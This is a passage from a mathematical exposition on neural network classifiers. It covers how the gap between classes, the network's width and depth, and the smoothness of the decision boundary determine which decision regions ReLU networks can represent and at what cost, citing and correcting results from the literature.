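On C₊ the distance to C₊ is 0 and the distance to C₋ is at least δ, so s ≥ 1. On C₋ the roles are reversed, so s ≤ −1. The decision boundary for threshold 0 consists of the points equally far from both classes.

The Lipschitz constant of the score s, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, is at most 2/δ. If x moves by a distance t, each of the two distances changes by at most t, by the triangle inequality, so s changes by at most 2t/δ.

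If the classes lie in a cube, then by the universal approximation theorem some finite network G stays within ½ of s everywhere in that cube. G is then at least ½ on C₊ and at most −½ on C₋, so with threshold 0 it makes no error on either class. Cybenko's Theorem 3 allowed a small volume of wrong labels. That allowance is unnecessary here because s takes values between −1 and 1 only in the space between the classes, where there are no points to classify.

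The converse also holds, in a precise form. Suppose a score f has Lipschitz constant L, is at least 1 on C₊ and is at most −1 on C₋. For any x in C₊ and x′ in C₋,

2 ≤ f(x) − f(x′) ≤ L·|x − x′|.

Every such distance is therefore at least 2/L, so δ ≥ 2/L. E and Wojtowytsch (2020) proved this bound in *A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks* and noted that the distance-based score attains it, so 2/δ is the smallest possible L for a score that reaches ±1 on the classes. For several classes with one output each, they require the correct output to exceed each of the others by at least 1. The same argument then gives a Euclidean gap of at least √2/L between any two classes.

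Every finite ReLU network is Lipschitz, so if its score is at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other, the classes are separated by a positive distance. Correct labels alone do not require this separation. For example, the score x₁ has Lipschitz constant 1 and correctly labels the half-planes x₁ > 0 and x₁ < 0, even though the distance between them is 0. This is possible only because the score takes values arbitrarily close to the threshold, 0.

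### How large the weights must be

A positive gap guarantees a network, but the universal approximation theorem puts no limit on its size. E and Wojtowytsch obtained one by studying functions of the form

f(x) = average of a·ReLU(w·x + b),

where the average runs over a probability distribution of neurons (a, w, b), possibly infinitely many. The norm of f is the smallest average of |a|(|w| + |b|) that produces it. They call functions with a finite norm Barron functions. Among them are the functions whose Fourier transform has a finite first moment. The complexity Q of a classification problem is the smallest norm of a Barron function that reaches ±1 on the classes.

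For bounded data, Q is finite if and only if δ > 0. The Lipschitz bound shows that finite Q implies δ > 0. A single neuron has Lipschitz constant at most |a||w|, so a function of norm Q has Lipschitz constant at most Q, and therefore Q ≥ 2/δ.

For the other direction, let the data lie in a ball of radius R around the origin. Give every point in the ball of radius R + δ the value 1 or −1 of the nearer class, put 0 outside, and smooth the result by averaging over balls of radius δ/2. All points within δ/2 of an input are nearer to that input's class, so the smoothed function still equals ±1 on the classes. Its Fourier transform has a finite first moment, which makes it a Barron function. E and Wojtowytsch state the resulting bound as

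Q ≤ c_d·((R + δ)/δ)^d,

where c_d depends only on the dimension.

The bound needs a correction. Two points at distance δ fit in a ball of radius δ. For that ball the bound is c_d·2^d, which doesn't depend on δ, but Q is at least 2/δ. The error comes from an extra factor of δ in the paper's Fourier transform of the smoothing function. Without that factor, Q grows at most like 1/δ^(d+1) for data in a ball of fixed size. It is still true that Q is finite exactly when δ is positive.

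Easy problems stay far below this worst case. Suppose C₊ lies where x₁ ≥ δ/2 and C₋ where x₁ ≤ −δ/2. E and Wojtowytsch propose the score x₁/δ, but this reaches only ±½ at the edges of the classes. The score has to be 2x₁/δ, and writing it as (2/δ)[ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)] gives a norm of 4/δ, twice their figure. One can do better with

(2/δ)·ReLU(x₁ + δ/2) − 1,

which equals −1 on C₋ and is at least 1 on C₊. If the constant counts as a neuron with w = 0, the norm is 2/δ + 2. This is within 2 of the smallest possible value, in any dimension.

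Two concentric spheres cost only a little more. Let the outer radius be R and the inner radius R − δ. The score depends only on |x|, and |x| is proportional to the average of ReLU(w·x) over all directions w, with a factor of about √(2πd). E and Wojtowytsch obtain

Q ≤ 1 + 2R/δ + 4√(2πd + 1)/δ,

so the dimension enters only through a square root.

The hard cases are irregular labellings. Take the grid points with spacing δ in the cube [−1, 1]^d, where 1/δ is a whole number. There are n = ((2 + δ)/δ)^d of them, and every labelling of them has a gap of at least δ. Suppose every labelling had complexity at most Q. Then, however one chose the labels at random, some function of norm at most Q would agree with them perfectly. But E and Wojtowytsch also cite a limit on how well such functions can match random labels. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the best match averages at most 2Q√(log(2d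 + 2)/n). At least one labelling therefore has

Q ≥ √n / (2√log(2d + 2)).

The paper states the bound as Q ≥ ((2 + δ)/δ)^(d/2), which is √n without the logarithmic factor. For δ = 0.1 and d = 10, this gives about 4.1 million, and including the logarithmic factor lowers it to about 1.2 million.

| Classes with gap 0.1 in 10 dimensions | Complexity Q |
|---|---|
| Two half-spaces | between 20 and 22 |
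| Two concentric spheres, outer radius 1 | between 20 and about 340 |
| Hardest labelling of the grid | at least about 1.2 million |

The same gap can therefore go with very different complexities, and the shape of the classes accounts for the difference.

The complexity Q measures the size of the weights, but it also gives an upper bound on the number of neurons needed. For data in [−1, 1]^d, E and Wojtowytsch show that some network with one hidden layer of m neurons mislabels inputs with probability at most Q²/m. If m is at least (d + 1)Q², some network has error probability 0. These bounds can be very loose. With Q = 22 in 10 dimensions, the second bound is 5,324 neurons, although a single ReLU separates the two half-spaces.

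Depth can change the complexity of a problem, but it does not make more problems solvable in this sense. The function spaces that E and Wojtowytsch consider for deeper networks contain all Barron functions and only Lipschitz functions, so a positive gap is again necessary and sufficient.

### Digital inputs always have a gap

Two classes of data stored on a computer are always separated by some gap, because the stored values are discrete. In an 8-bit image, for example, each pixel value is a multiple of 1/255, so two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel. If the distance between images is the largest difference in any pixel value, then however all possible 8-bit images are divided into two classes, the gap is at least 1/255. The distance-based score then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 510.

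The objection is correct, but it applies equally to labels chosen by tossing a coin for each image, or by whether the sum of all pixel values, counted in steps of 1/255, is even. In the second case, brightening one pixel by one step changes the label, so any score that reaches ±1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 510. For such data, only the size of the gap is therefore informative. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has a measured gap of 0.212, so a distance-based score for two of its classes needs a Lipschitz constant of at most about 9.4.

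The argument assumes that each image has only one label. If the same image occurs with two labels, the classes overlap, and no classifier can predict both labels correctly.

### Measured gaps

Yang and colleagues measured the gap in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (selected classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet). For every training image and every test image, they used an exact search to find the nearest training image with a different label, again measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. As a control, they repeated the measurements with randomly assigned labels.

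| Dataset | Smallest training–training distance | Smallest test–training distance | Training–training, random labels | Lipschitz constant 2/δ for the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 9.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 21.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 | 11.1 |

Two of the gaps are positive only because Yang and colleagues left out a few images. In SVHN, one image appeared twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another image labelled 1 was plainly a 5. They removed three of the 73,257 training examples. In Restricted ImageNet, they left out three pairs of identical images, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, both gaps are 0. Removing wrong labels is reasonable if the question is whether the true classes are separated,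 but training on the original files still includes those labels.

The gap also depends on the measure of distance. With Euclidean distance, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) reports about 3 million triples of CIFAR-10 training images from three different classes whose balls of radius 3 share a point. Classes are less well separated in tables of measurements, such as age or income, than in images. Moshkovitz and colleagues had to delete points from their datasets, in most cases fewer than 12 per cent, to obtain a gap of at least 0.1.

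Yang and colleagues concluded from their measurements that a classifier can stay correct under small changes to its input. They call a distribution r-separated if its classes are at least 2r apart, so δ = 2r. The classifier in their theorem gives each class i the score dist(x, class i)/r and chooses the class with the smallest score. At an input of class i, the score for class i is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the label stays correct. For two classes, this is the distance-based score again, with Lipschitz constant 1/r = 2/δ.

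Practical networks do not compute distances to whole classes, so ordinary networks were also trained with the test images included. These networks correctly labelled 99.99 per cent of the MNIST test images and all of the SVHN and CIFAR-10 test images. This does not measure accuracy on new data, but it shows that networks of standard size can fit these labels.

Ordinary training does not seem to find scores that change this slowly. For a CIFAR-10 network with 93.8 per cent test accuracy, Yang and colleagues measured an average local Lipschitz constant of about 426. A method that penalises changes in the output near the training images reduced it to 13, but accuracy fell to 84.5 per cent. These figures are only loosely comparable with 9.4, because they add up the changes in all ten outputs, and because multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the figures but not the predicted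 labels.

### From samples to distributions

A gap between classes in a finite sample is weak evidence of a gap in the underlying distribution. For example, 50,000 images of random noise could be generated in the format of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two such images are within t of each other with probability (2t − t²)^3072, so the closest of the 1.25 billion pairs are typically about 0.92 apart. Any labelling of these images therefore has a gap of about 0.92, more than four times that of CIFAR-10. But the noise can produce any point of the cube, so two classes that divide the cube between them have no gap.

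The control with random labels is therefore more informative than the gap itself. On CIFAR-10, random labels already produce a gap of 0.125, and the real labels increase it to 0.212. The increase shows that the closest pairs of images tend to belong to the same class. It does not show that photographs of cats and dogs stay a minimum distance apart as more are collected, since new images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. E and Wojtowytsch similarly note that the complexity of a sample is never larger than that of its distribution.

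Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions and their measurements concern samples, so together they do not imply perfect accuracy on new images. They argue that, even if the classes come close, images that close to another class are too rare to appear in the test sets, so one can still expect high accuracy there.

Later checks have mostly looked for identical images with conflicting labels. In samples of the training data, *OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2025) found 4 among 40,000 images of Tiny ImageNet (a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet), 3 among 20,000 of CIFAR-100, 8 among 40,000 of the full ImageNet and none in CIFAR-10. The paper also reports that images of different classes are typically far apart in the outputs of trained networks. This is weaker evidence, because separation depends on the closest pair, and the networks had learned to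 separate the classes.

In the full ImageNet collection, the gap between training and validation images is certainly 0. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) counts 831 training images that are exact copies of validation images but have different labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) also gives examples of copies shared between the two sets, some with wrong labels. Correcting individual labels would not solve the problem because, according to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), a handful of pairs of classes divide visually indistinguishable groups of images. For such pairs, a positive gap in the distribution is implausible however clean the sample is.

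### Classes that touch

Mhaskar and O'Dowd replace a single gap with a sequence of smaller ones. For every sufficiently small η > 0, they require the set of possible inputs to split into finitely many pieces at least 2η apart, plus a remainder. The probability that an input falls in the remainder must go to 0 as η does. For example, two squares that share an edge have no gap between them. Removing the strip of points within η of that edge leaves two pieces 2η apart, and if the inputs are uniformly distributed, the strip's probability is proportional to η.

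They aim to find the pieces from unlabelled samples and then ask for one label per piece. They place a narrow bump at each sample point, add up the bumps, and keep the points where the sum exceeds a fixed fraction of its maximum. Under their conditions, with high probability, the set they keep splits into parts that closely match the pieces and are at least η apart. The number of samples required grows roughly as 1/η^α, where α is the dimension of the data.

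The theorem covers touching classes only if the remainder's probability falls at least as fast as η^α. In the example of the two squares, α is 2 but the strip's probability falls only as fast as η, so the theorem does not apply to pieces that match the classes. It suits classes with very little data near their common boundary.

Representation is easier, and the two squares cause no difficulty. With the strip removed, δ = 2η and the distance-based score has Lipschitz constant at most 1/η, so some finite network labels everything outside the strip correctly. Its error probability is at most the probability of the strip. Halving η doubles the allowed slope, and the benefit depends on how much probability lies near the boundary, which the margin condition expresses as a power of the distance.

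## How width and depth limit the shape of decision regions

So far, we have placed no limit on the number of neurons in a network. A network of fixed width and depth can produce only certain shapes of decision region, whatever its weights.

One hidden layer of ReLUs can draw any convex polytope exactly. A convex polytope is a region cut out by m inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, such as a triangle or a cube, and it is the set where

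ReLU(a₁·x − b₁) + … + ReLU(a_m·x − b_m) ≤ 0.

Each term is 0 on the inner side of its face and positive on the outer side, so the sum is 0 on the polytope and positive everywhere else. The network needs one neuron per face. Because the sum equals the threshold on the whole polytope, a tiny error in the sum could mislabel all of it. Raising the threshold from 0 to a small ε lets the classifier tolerate small errors but slightly changes the shape of the region. The unit square, for example, becomes an octagon that extends at most ε beyond the square.

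A bounded polytope in d dimensions has at least d + 1 faces (three for a triangle, four for a tetrahedron), so this construction needs at least d + 1 neurons to enclose a bounded region. The same lower limit applies to deep networks.

### Networks that never widen

A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that some networks have only connected decision regions. Their theorem has three premises:

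- No hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, and the first is no wider than the input.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, which here means that no neuron's list of weights is a combination of the others'.
- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and takes every real value.

The number of layers and the number of classes do not matter.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the space of the last hidden layer's outputs, the points where class j has the largest score form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected. Undoing the activation function keeps this set connected because the function has a continuous inverse. Undoing the weighted sums also keeps it connected, provided the weight matrices have full rank and no layer is wider than the one before it. Under these conditions, the sums reach every point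 of the next space, and the inputs that lead to a given point form a flat set (a point, a line, a plane and so on) that shifts continuously as the point moves. Repeating these two steps for each layer shows that the decision region in the input space is connected.

All three premises are necessary. The network g = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which solved XOR, has two inputs and two hidden neurons, yet its region with label 1 consists of two separate half-planes. The neurons' weight lists, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are multiples of each other, so the weight matrix has rank 1. The leaky ReLU equals s for positive s and αs for negative s, with a small α > 0. Using it in place of the ReLU satisfies the third premise, but the region still consists of two half-planes, so the low rank alone causes the separation.

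For the first premise, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a leaky ReLU network with two inputs, a first hidden layer of one neuron and a second of two. The network assigns the points where x₁ + x₂ > 2 or x₁ + x₂ < −4 to one class. (The paper prints "and" instead of "or", which would leave the region empty.) No layer is wider than the input, but the second hidden layer is wider than the first. The second layer's inputs lie on a line, which it maps to a curve in the plane, and a connected set in the plane can intersect that curve in separate pieces.

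The ReLU fails the third premise, because it is constant for negative arguments and never negative. Nguyen and colleagues show that the theorem is indeed false for it, with a network whose score, after rescaling, is

D = 1 − h₁ − h₂ + 3·ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 3), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂).

A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each and full-rank weights computes D. D is 1 at (0, 0) and 4 at (0, 6), but at most −1 along the line x₂ = 2, so the region D > 0 has a piece on each side of that line.

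The paper leaves open whether the activation has to take every real value. The same example shows that this requirement cannot be dropped for networks with two or more hidden layers. The softplus function log(1 + eˢ) is strictly increasing but always positive, and its rescaled version log(1 + e¹⁰ˢ)/10 is within 0.07 of ReLU(s) for every s. Replacing the ReLU with this rescaled version changes D by less than 0.7 at every point of the plane, so the two pieces stay separate. For networks with one hidden layer, Nguyen and colleagues prove that any continuous, strictly increasing activation is enough, including softplus and the logistic sigmoid.

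Even where the theorem applies, the connection may lie far from the data. Take a leaky ReLU σ with α = 0.1 and give label 1 where

σ(x₁ + 0.001x₂ − 1) + σ(−x₁ + 0.001x₂ − 1) + 0.1 > 0.

All the premises hold, so this region is connected. But on the line x₁ = 0, the inequality holds only for x₂ > 500. If the data lie in a box a few units wide, the region appears there as two pieces, roughly x₁ > 1.1 and x₁ < −1.1, and the part that connects them doesn't affect accuracy.

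Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks on a task in the plane where one class had separate parts. A hidden layer of two leaky ReLUs learned little more than a straight dividing line, while three produced disconnected regions. In a second experiment, they rotated one image of the digit 1. Rotations of up to 5 degrees formed the first class, and those of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the second. A network with 784 hidden neurons, as many as there are pixels, fitted all the training images. The theorem implies that its region for the second class had to connect the left-leaning and right-leaning digits. The researchers found a connecting path through a slightly altered upright digit, and the network assigned images all along the path to the second class with high confidence. They argue that narrow networks are therefore easier to fool. The experiment is weak support for this,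 because it included no network wider than the input and the theorem does not require the path to pass close to the other class.

### Enclosing a bounded region

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved a weaker result under much weaker assumptions. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. The layers may narrow and widen again, the weight matrices may have any rank, and the activation may be the ReLU or any continuous, strictly monotonic function. Both pieces of the region D > 0 above are unbounded, consistent with the theorem.

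*Topological properties of basins of attraction* (Beise and Dias Da Cruz, 2020) later gave a short proof for two classes and an increasing activation. It shows that the score of a network with at most d neurons per hidden layer, restricted to a closed and bounded set, takes its largest and smallest values on the set's boundary. Idle neurons can be added until every hidden layer has d neurons, so that each layer maps d-dimensional space into itself. If the weight matrices are invertible, every boundary point of the set's image comes from a boundary point of the set, even if the ReLU flattens parts of the image. The final weighted sum takes its largest and smallest values at boundary points of the image, and so at boundary points of the original set. If some matrix is not invertible, one can move from any interior point to the boundary in a direction that the matrix maps to zero, without changing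 the score.

A region cannot have a bounded piece, because the score would then be above the threshold inside the piece but not on its boundary, which contradicts the result.

The activation function must be monotonic. As shown earlier, a network with two squaring neurons can represent a disc in the plane exactly, even though it is no wider than its input. The number of classes also matters, because Beise and colleagues count the output layer in the width. With two inputs and four classes, a network can compute the scores x₁, x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and 1 without a hidden layer, yet the fourth class has the highest score exactly on the triangle where x₁ < 1, x₂ < 1 and x₁ + x₂ > −1.

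In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) give another proof for ReLU networks and credit Jesse Johnson, and Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke, with discovering the result independently. Hanin and Sellke also showed that, when depth is unlimited, the minimum width ReLU networks with d inputs and q outputs need for universal approximation is between d + 1 and d + q, so it is exactly d + 1 for a single score. Beise and colleagues extended the lower bound to other monotonic activations. They showed that a network of width d cannot approximate to within ½ a function that is −1 at the centre of a cube and 1 on its surface, because the region where the network's score is negative would have to be bounded, which is impossible at that width.

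### A disc inside a ring

Let class 1 be the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and let class 0 be the ring of points whose distance from the origin is between 2 and 3. The classes are a distance of 1 apart, so a continuous score can separate them. However, no ReLU network of width 2 can label both classes correctly, whatever its depth. If one did, the connected piece of its label-1 region that contains the disc could not cross the ring, so it would be bounded.

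A third neuron in a single hidden layer is enough. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees to one another, and let

S(x) = ReLU(u₁·x) + ReLU(u₂·x) + ReLU(u₃·x).

The three vectors sum to zero, so the positive and negative values among the uᵢ·x cancel, and S(x) is half the sum of their absolute values. At distance r from the origin, S lies between 0.866r and r, so it is at most 1 on the disc and at least 1.73 on the ring. Assigning label 1 where S ≤ 1.3 classifies the disc and the ring correctly, and the decision boundary is a regular hexagon.

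With three neurons, the hidden layer maps the plane to a bowl-shaped surface in three-dimensional space, and the output neuron cuts off the bottom of the bowl with a plane. With only two neurons, the hidden layer maps the plane into two-dimensional space, so it cannot form a bowl, which requires three dimensions.

The hexagon works for any ring whose inner radius is more than about 1.155 times the disc's radius. For narrower gaps, Hanin and Sellke's result guarantees that a network of width 3 with enough layers can separate the disc from the ring.

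Grigsby and Lindsey proved, however, that when a network has a single hidden layer of width d + 1, each of its decision regions has at most one bounded piece for all but finitely many thresholds. So in the plane, one hidden layer of three ReLUs can enclose one disc, but not two discs with a separate ring around each.

The reason is easiest to see in the plane, where the three neurons switch on or off along three lines and the score is linear in every cell between them. On a bounded piece of the region above the threshold, the score takes its largest value at a point where two of the lines cross. Any two crossing points lie on a common line, with no other crossing between them, so the score is linear from one to the other. If the score is above the threshold at both points, it is also above the threshold everywhere between them, so they belong to the same piece. In d dimensions, any two points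 where d of the hyperplanes cross lie on d − 1 common hyperplanes, and the same argument applies along the line where those hyperplanes meet.

Beise and colleagues tested the width limit by training ReLU networks to separate two concentric spheres, one with twice the radius of the other, in d = 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. They used networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers of width d or d + 1 and trained each design 100 times. Only networks of width d + 1 reached 100 per cent accuracy on the test points. Some designs of that width in 8 and 20 dimensions never did, although weights that separate the spheres exist for at least some depth.

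They found no such threshold on images. Networks much narrower than the 784-pixel input fitted every training image of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and EMNIST (handwritten letters). This is consistent with the theorem, which restricts whole regions, because a region can still extend to infinity by passing between a finite set of images. The width limit matters when one class surrounds another in all d dimensions, and there was no sign that these image classes do.

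### Folding an interval

With one input, d + 1 is 2, and a network with two neurons per layer can represent very complicated regions if it has many layers. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, showed this using the n = 2ᵏ points 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n, labelled alternately 0 and 1.

The deep network repeats the tent map T, which rises from 0 to 1 on [0, ½] and falls back to 0 on [½, 1]. On [0, 1], two ReLUs compute it:

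T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further composition doubles the number of tents, so Tᵏ has 2ᵏ linear pieces, with slopes of 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ. It equals 0 at even multiples of 1/n and 1 at odd multiples, so the threshold ½ labels every point correctly. The network has k hidden layers of two neurons each.

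Adding neurons to a layer is a much slower way to create pieces. A sum of two piecewise linear functions with p and q pieces has at most p + q pieces, while their composition can have pq. A ReLU network with l layers of at most w neurons, counting the output neuron as a layer, therefore has at most (2w)ˡ pieces. A function with p pieces crosses ½ so rarely that its label is constant on each of at most 2p intervals. Intervals with one or two of the n points contain at most 4p points in total. In every other interval the correct labels alternate while the network's label does not, so at least a third of the points there are wrong. The proportion of errors is thus at least

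(n − 4(2w)ˡ)/(3n).

If w ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1), then (2w)ˡ is at most n/8 and the network mislabels at least one sixth of the points. For a fixed number of layers, the width must therefore grow exponentially with k to bring the error below one sixth.

A tighter bound is possible for networks with one hidden layer and an unrestricted weighted sum at the end. N ReLUs give at most N + 1 pieces, so the predicted label changes at most N + 1 times and the network mislabels at least (n − N − 2)/2 points. For k = 10 there are 1,024 points. The deep network labels them all correctly with 20 hidden neurons, while a network with 100 neurons in one hidden layer mislabels at least 461 (45 per cent). A single hidden layer needs at least 1,022 neurons to make no errors.

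Depth reduces the number of neurons needed here, but not the steepness required. The gap between the classes is 1/2ᵏ, so a score that equals 0 on one class and 1 on the other must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 2ᵏ, which is exactly the constant of Tᵏ.

*Better Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks through the lens of Dynamical Systems* (2020) argues that classification error is a weak way to compare continuous functions. A score that oscillates between 0.49 and 0.51 differs from the constant ½ by at most 0.01, yet thresholding makes the two look very different. This objection does not affect the result above, because only the labels matter for a classifier. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, also proved that the function values themselves differ on average. For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes a function that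 differs by at least 1/64 on average, over the unit cube, from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons.

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the advantage of depth comes from repeated composition and does not depend on high-dimensional geometry. Zhao adds that the theorem does not show that practical tasks have this structure, or that training would find the compact deep network. Some experimental evidence supports the reservation about training. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) replaced eight alternating points with eight alternating blocks of 1,000 points in a training test, because deep, narrow networks were hard to train on so few examples.

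### Counting pieces and holes

In more than one dimension, regions can differ in their holes as well as in their number of pieces. Betti numbers count both, with β₀ counting connected pieces and β₁, β₂ and so on counting holes of increasing dimension. In the plane, β₁ counts the holes a region surrounds, so a disc has β₁ = 0 and a ring has β₁ = 1, while both have β₀ = 1. In three dimensions, β₁ counts tunnels, like the one through a doughnut, and β₂ counts enclosed cavities, like the inside of a hollow ball.

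Folding produces large Betti numbers cheaply. Apply the tent map k times to each of two coordinates, with k ≥ 2, and give label 1 where

Tᵏ(x₁) + Tᵏ(x₂) ≥ 3/2.

This takes k hidden layers with four neurons each. Each Tᵏ has 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks, and the sum reaches 3/2 only near points where both coordinates are at a peak. The region with label 1 therefore consists of 4ᵏ⁻¹ separate diamonds, and the region with label 0 is one connected piece with 4ᵏ⁻¹ holes.

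N neurons in one hidden layer cut the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 cells. The score is linear in each cell, so each cell contains at most one connected piece of a decision region, and the region cannot have more pieces than there are cells.

| Hidden neurons | Pieces from folding, four neurons per layer | Upper limit for one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 37 |
| 20 | 256 | 211 |
| 40 | 262,144 | 821 |

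In this comparison, depth gives small networks no advantage. With 40 neurons, however, folding produces more than 300 times as many pieces as one hidden layer could, and a single layer would need at least 724 neurons to match that number.

Bianchini and Scarselli (2014), in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*, were the first to measure decision regions by Betti numbers. They summed each region's Betti numbers and found an exponential gap in this total between deep sigmoid networks and sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. Because the total cannot distinguish many pieces from many holes, Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, bounded each Betti number separately for ReLU networks.

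Let the hidden layers have widths n₁, …, n_L, with at least 2d neurons in each and at least 4d in the last. Let M be the product of 2⌊n_ℓ/(2d)⌋ over all hidden layers except the last, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ergen and Grillo's networks fold the unit cube so that each of Mᵈ small cubes maps onto the whole cube, and then carve nested shells around the corners where small cubes meet. For a fixed dimension d, the number of pieces β₀ grows at least in proportion to Mᵈ·n_L, and the Betti number β_k grows at least in proportion to Mᵏ·n_L for k from 1 to d − 1. Since M is a product over layers, these numbers grow exponentially with depth. Sufficiently small changes to the weights leave the Betti numbers within the cube unchanged.

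They also show that β₀ and β_{d−1} grow at most in proportion to (n₁·…·n_L)^d, and the Betti numbers in between at most in proportion to (n₁·…·n_L)^(d²). For fixed depth and dimension, all the Betti numbers therefore grow at most polynomially with the width. Two hidden layers can still reach any prescribed Betti numbers if they are wide enough.

Ergen and Grillo conclude that data with very large Betti numbers require a deep network to keep the network small. This inference is doubtful, because a decision region need not have the same topology as the class it contains. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, gives the example of two tori (doughnut surfaces) on opposite sides of a plane. Each torus has holes, but a single neuron can separate them, and the resulting decision regions are half-spaces, which have no holes. Similarly, in two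 dimensions, moving the disc from inside the ring to beside it leaves both classes' Betti numbers unchanged but allows a straight line to separate them. The bounds therefore limit how intricate a network's regions can be, but the intricacy needed to separate the classes depends on how they are arranged around each other.

Beshkov proposes measuring the topology of a network's set of outputs instead. A network with N inputs, 4N hidden neurons and 2N outputs can produce an N-dimensional torus as its output set, and the torus's Betti numbers add up to 2ᴺ. Beshkov intends the measure mainly for tasks without decision boundaries, such as predicting protein structures, and accepts that the usual measure probably suits classification better. For a two-class network with a single score, the new measure would reveal little, because the scores on any connected set of inputs form an interval.

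### Symmetry built into the network

Some limits on the shape of decision regions apply at any width or depth. If a network is designed so that a transformation of the input never changes its score, an input and its transformed version get the same label, so every decision region has that symmetry. For example, a network that gives an image and its mirror image the same score cannot distinguish "b" from "d" in a typeface where the two letters are mirror images.

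Leaving out the bias terms has a similar effect in a ReLU network. Multiplying the input by a positive number λ multiplies every neuron's output, and therefore the score, by λ. With threshold 0, the label depends only on the input's direction from the origin, so every decision region consists of whole rays, apart from the origin itself. No such network can separate the disc from the ring, because every ray from the origin passes through both.

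## How many neurons a decision boundary needs

A network that is wide and deep enough to enclose a region may still place the boundary inaccurately. A label function is constant on each side of its boundary, so the main difficulty is locating the jump between the two sides, which happens on a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy therefore depends largely on the smoothness and dimension of that surface.

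### Boundaries as graphs

The simplest case is a boundary that is the graph of a function. Let x′ stand for the first d − 1 coordinates of x. A horizon function equals 1 where x_d ≤ g(x′) and 0 elsewhere, for some continuous function g. Another coordinate can replace x_d, and the labels 0 and 1 can be swapped.

Suppose a network G approximates the function g whose graph is the decision boundary. The score G(x′) − x_d with threshold 0 gives label 1 to the points on or below the graph of G, so all the mislabeled points lie between the graphs of g and G. In the unit cube, the volume of these points is at most the average of |g − G|. Approximating a jump in d variables thus reduces to approximating a continuous function of d − 1 variables.

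Suppose a network must classify points in the unit square by whether x₂ ≤ x₁². Let G be the piecewise linear function that agrees with the parabola at 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. A single hidden layer can compute G on [0, 1] with n ReLUs and pass x₂ through with one more, so n + 1 neurons are enough to classify points by whether x₂ ≤ G(x₁). This network mislabels only the points between the parabola and the graph of G, a region with area exactly 1/(6n²). With n = 10, that is about 0.17 per cent of the square, and doubling n divides the error by four.

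The score G(x′) − x_d gives labels but does not come close to the values 0 and 1. A steep ramp corrects this. Let

H(s) = [ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − δ)]/δ,

which is 0 for s ≤ 0 and 1 for s ≥ δ. If G is within δ of g everywhere, then H(G(x′) − x_d) equals the horizon function except at points whose x_d is within 2δ of g(x′). The ramp costs two neurons and an extra hidden layer.

Most boundaries are not a single graph. A circle is the graph of a function of x₁ near its top and of x₂ near its right-hand side. The remedy is to cover the region with boxes in which the boundary is a graph, build a network for each box, and add them up. Each network must then output 0 outside its own box. For every coordinate, let tᵢ be a ramp that is 0 outside the box, rises to 1 just inside one wall and falls back to 0 at the opposite wall. If y is the local network's output, between 0 and 1, then

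ReLU(t₁(x₁) + … + t_d(x_d) + y − d)

equals y well inside the box, where every tᵢ is 1. Outside the box some tᵢ is 0, so the sum is at most 0 and so is the output. This neuron works like the logical AND of a threshold network, except that it also passes on the value of y. It can introduce errors only in thin strips along the walls of the boxes.

### The price of dimension

Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, used this plan for boundaries of smoothness β. For β = 1, g has a finite Lipschitz constant. For β = 2, its first derivatives also have finite Lipschitz constants, so the boundary cannot bend abruptly. Larger values of β place the same condition on higher derivatives.

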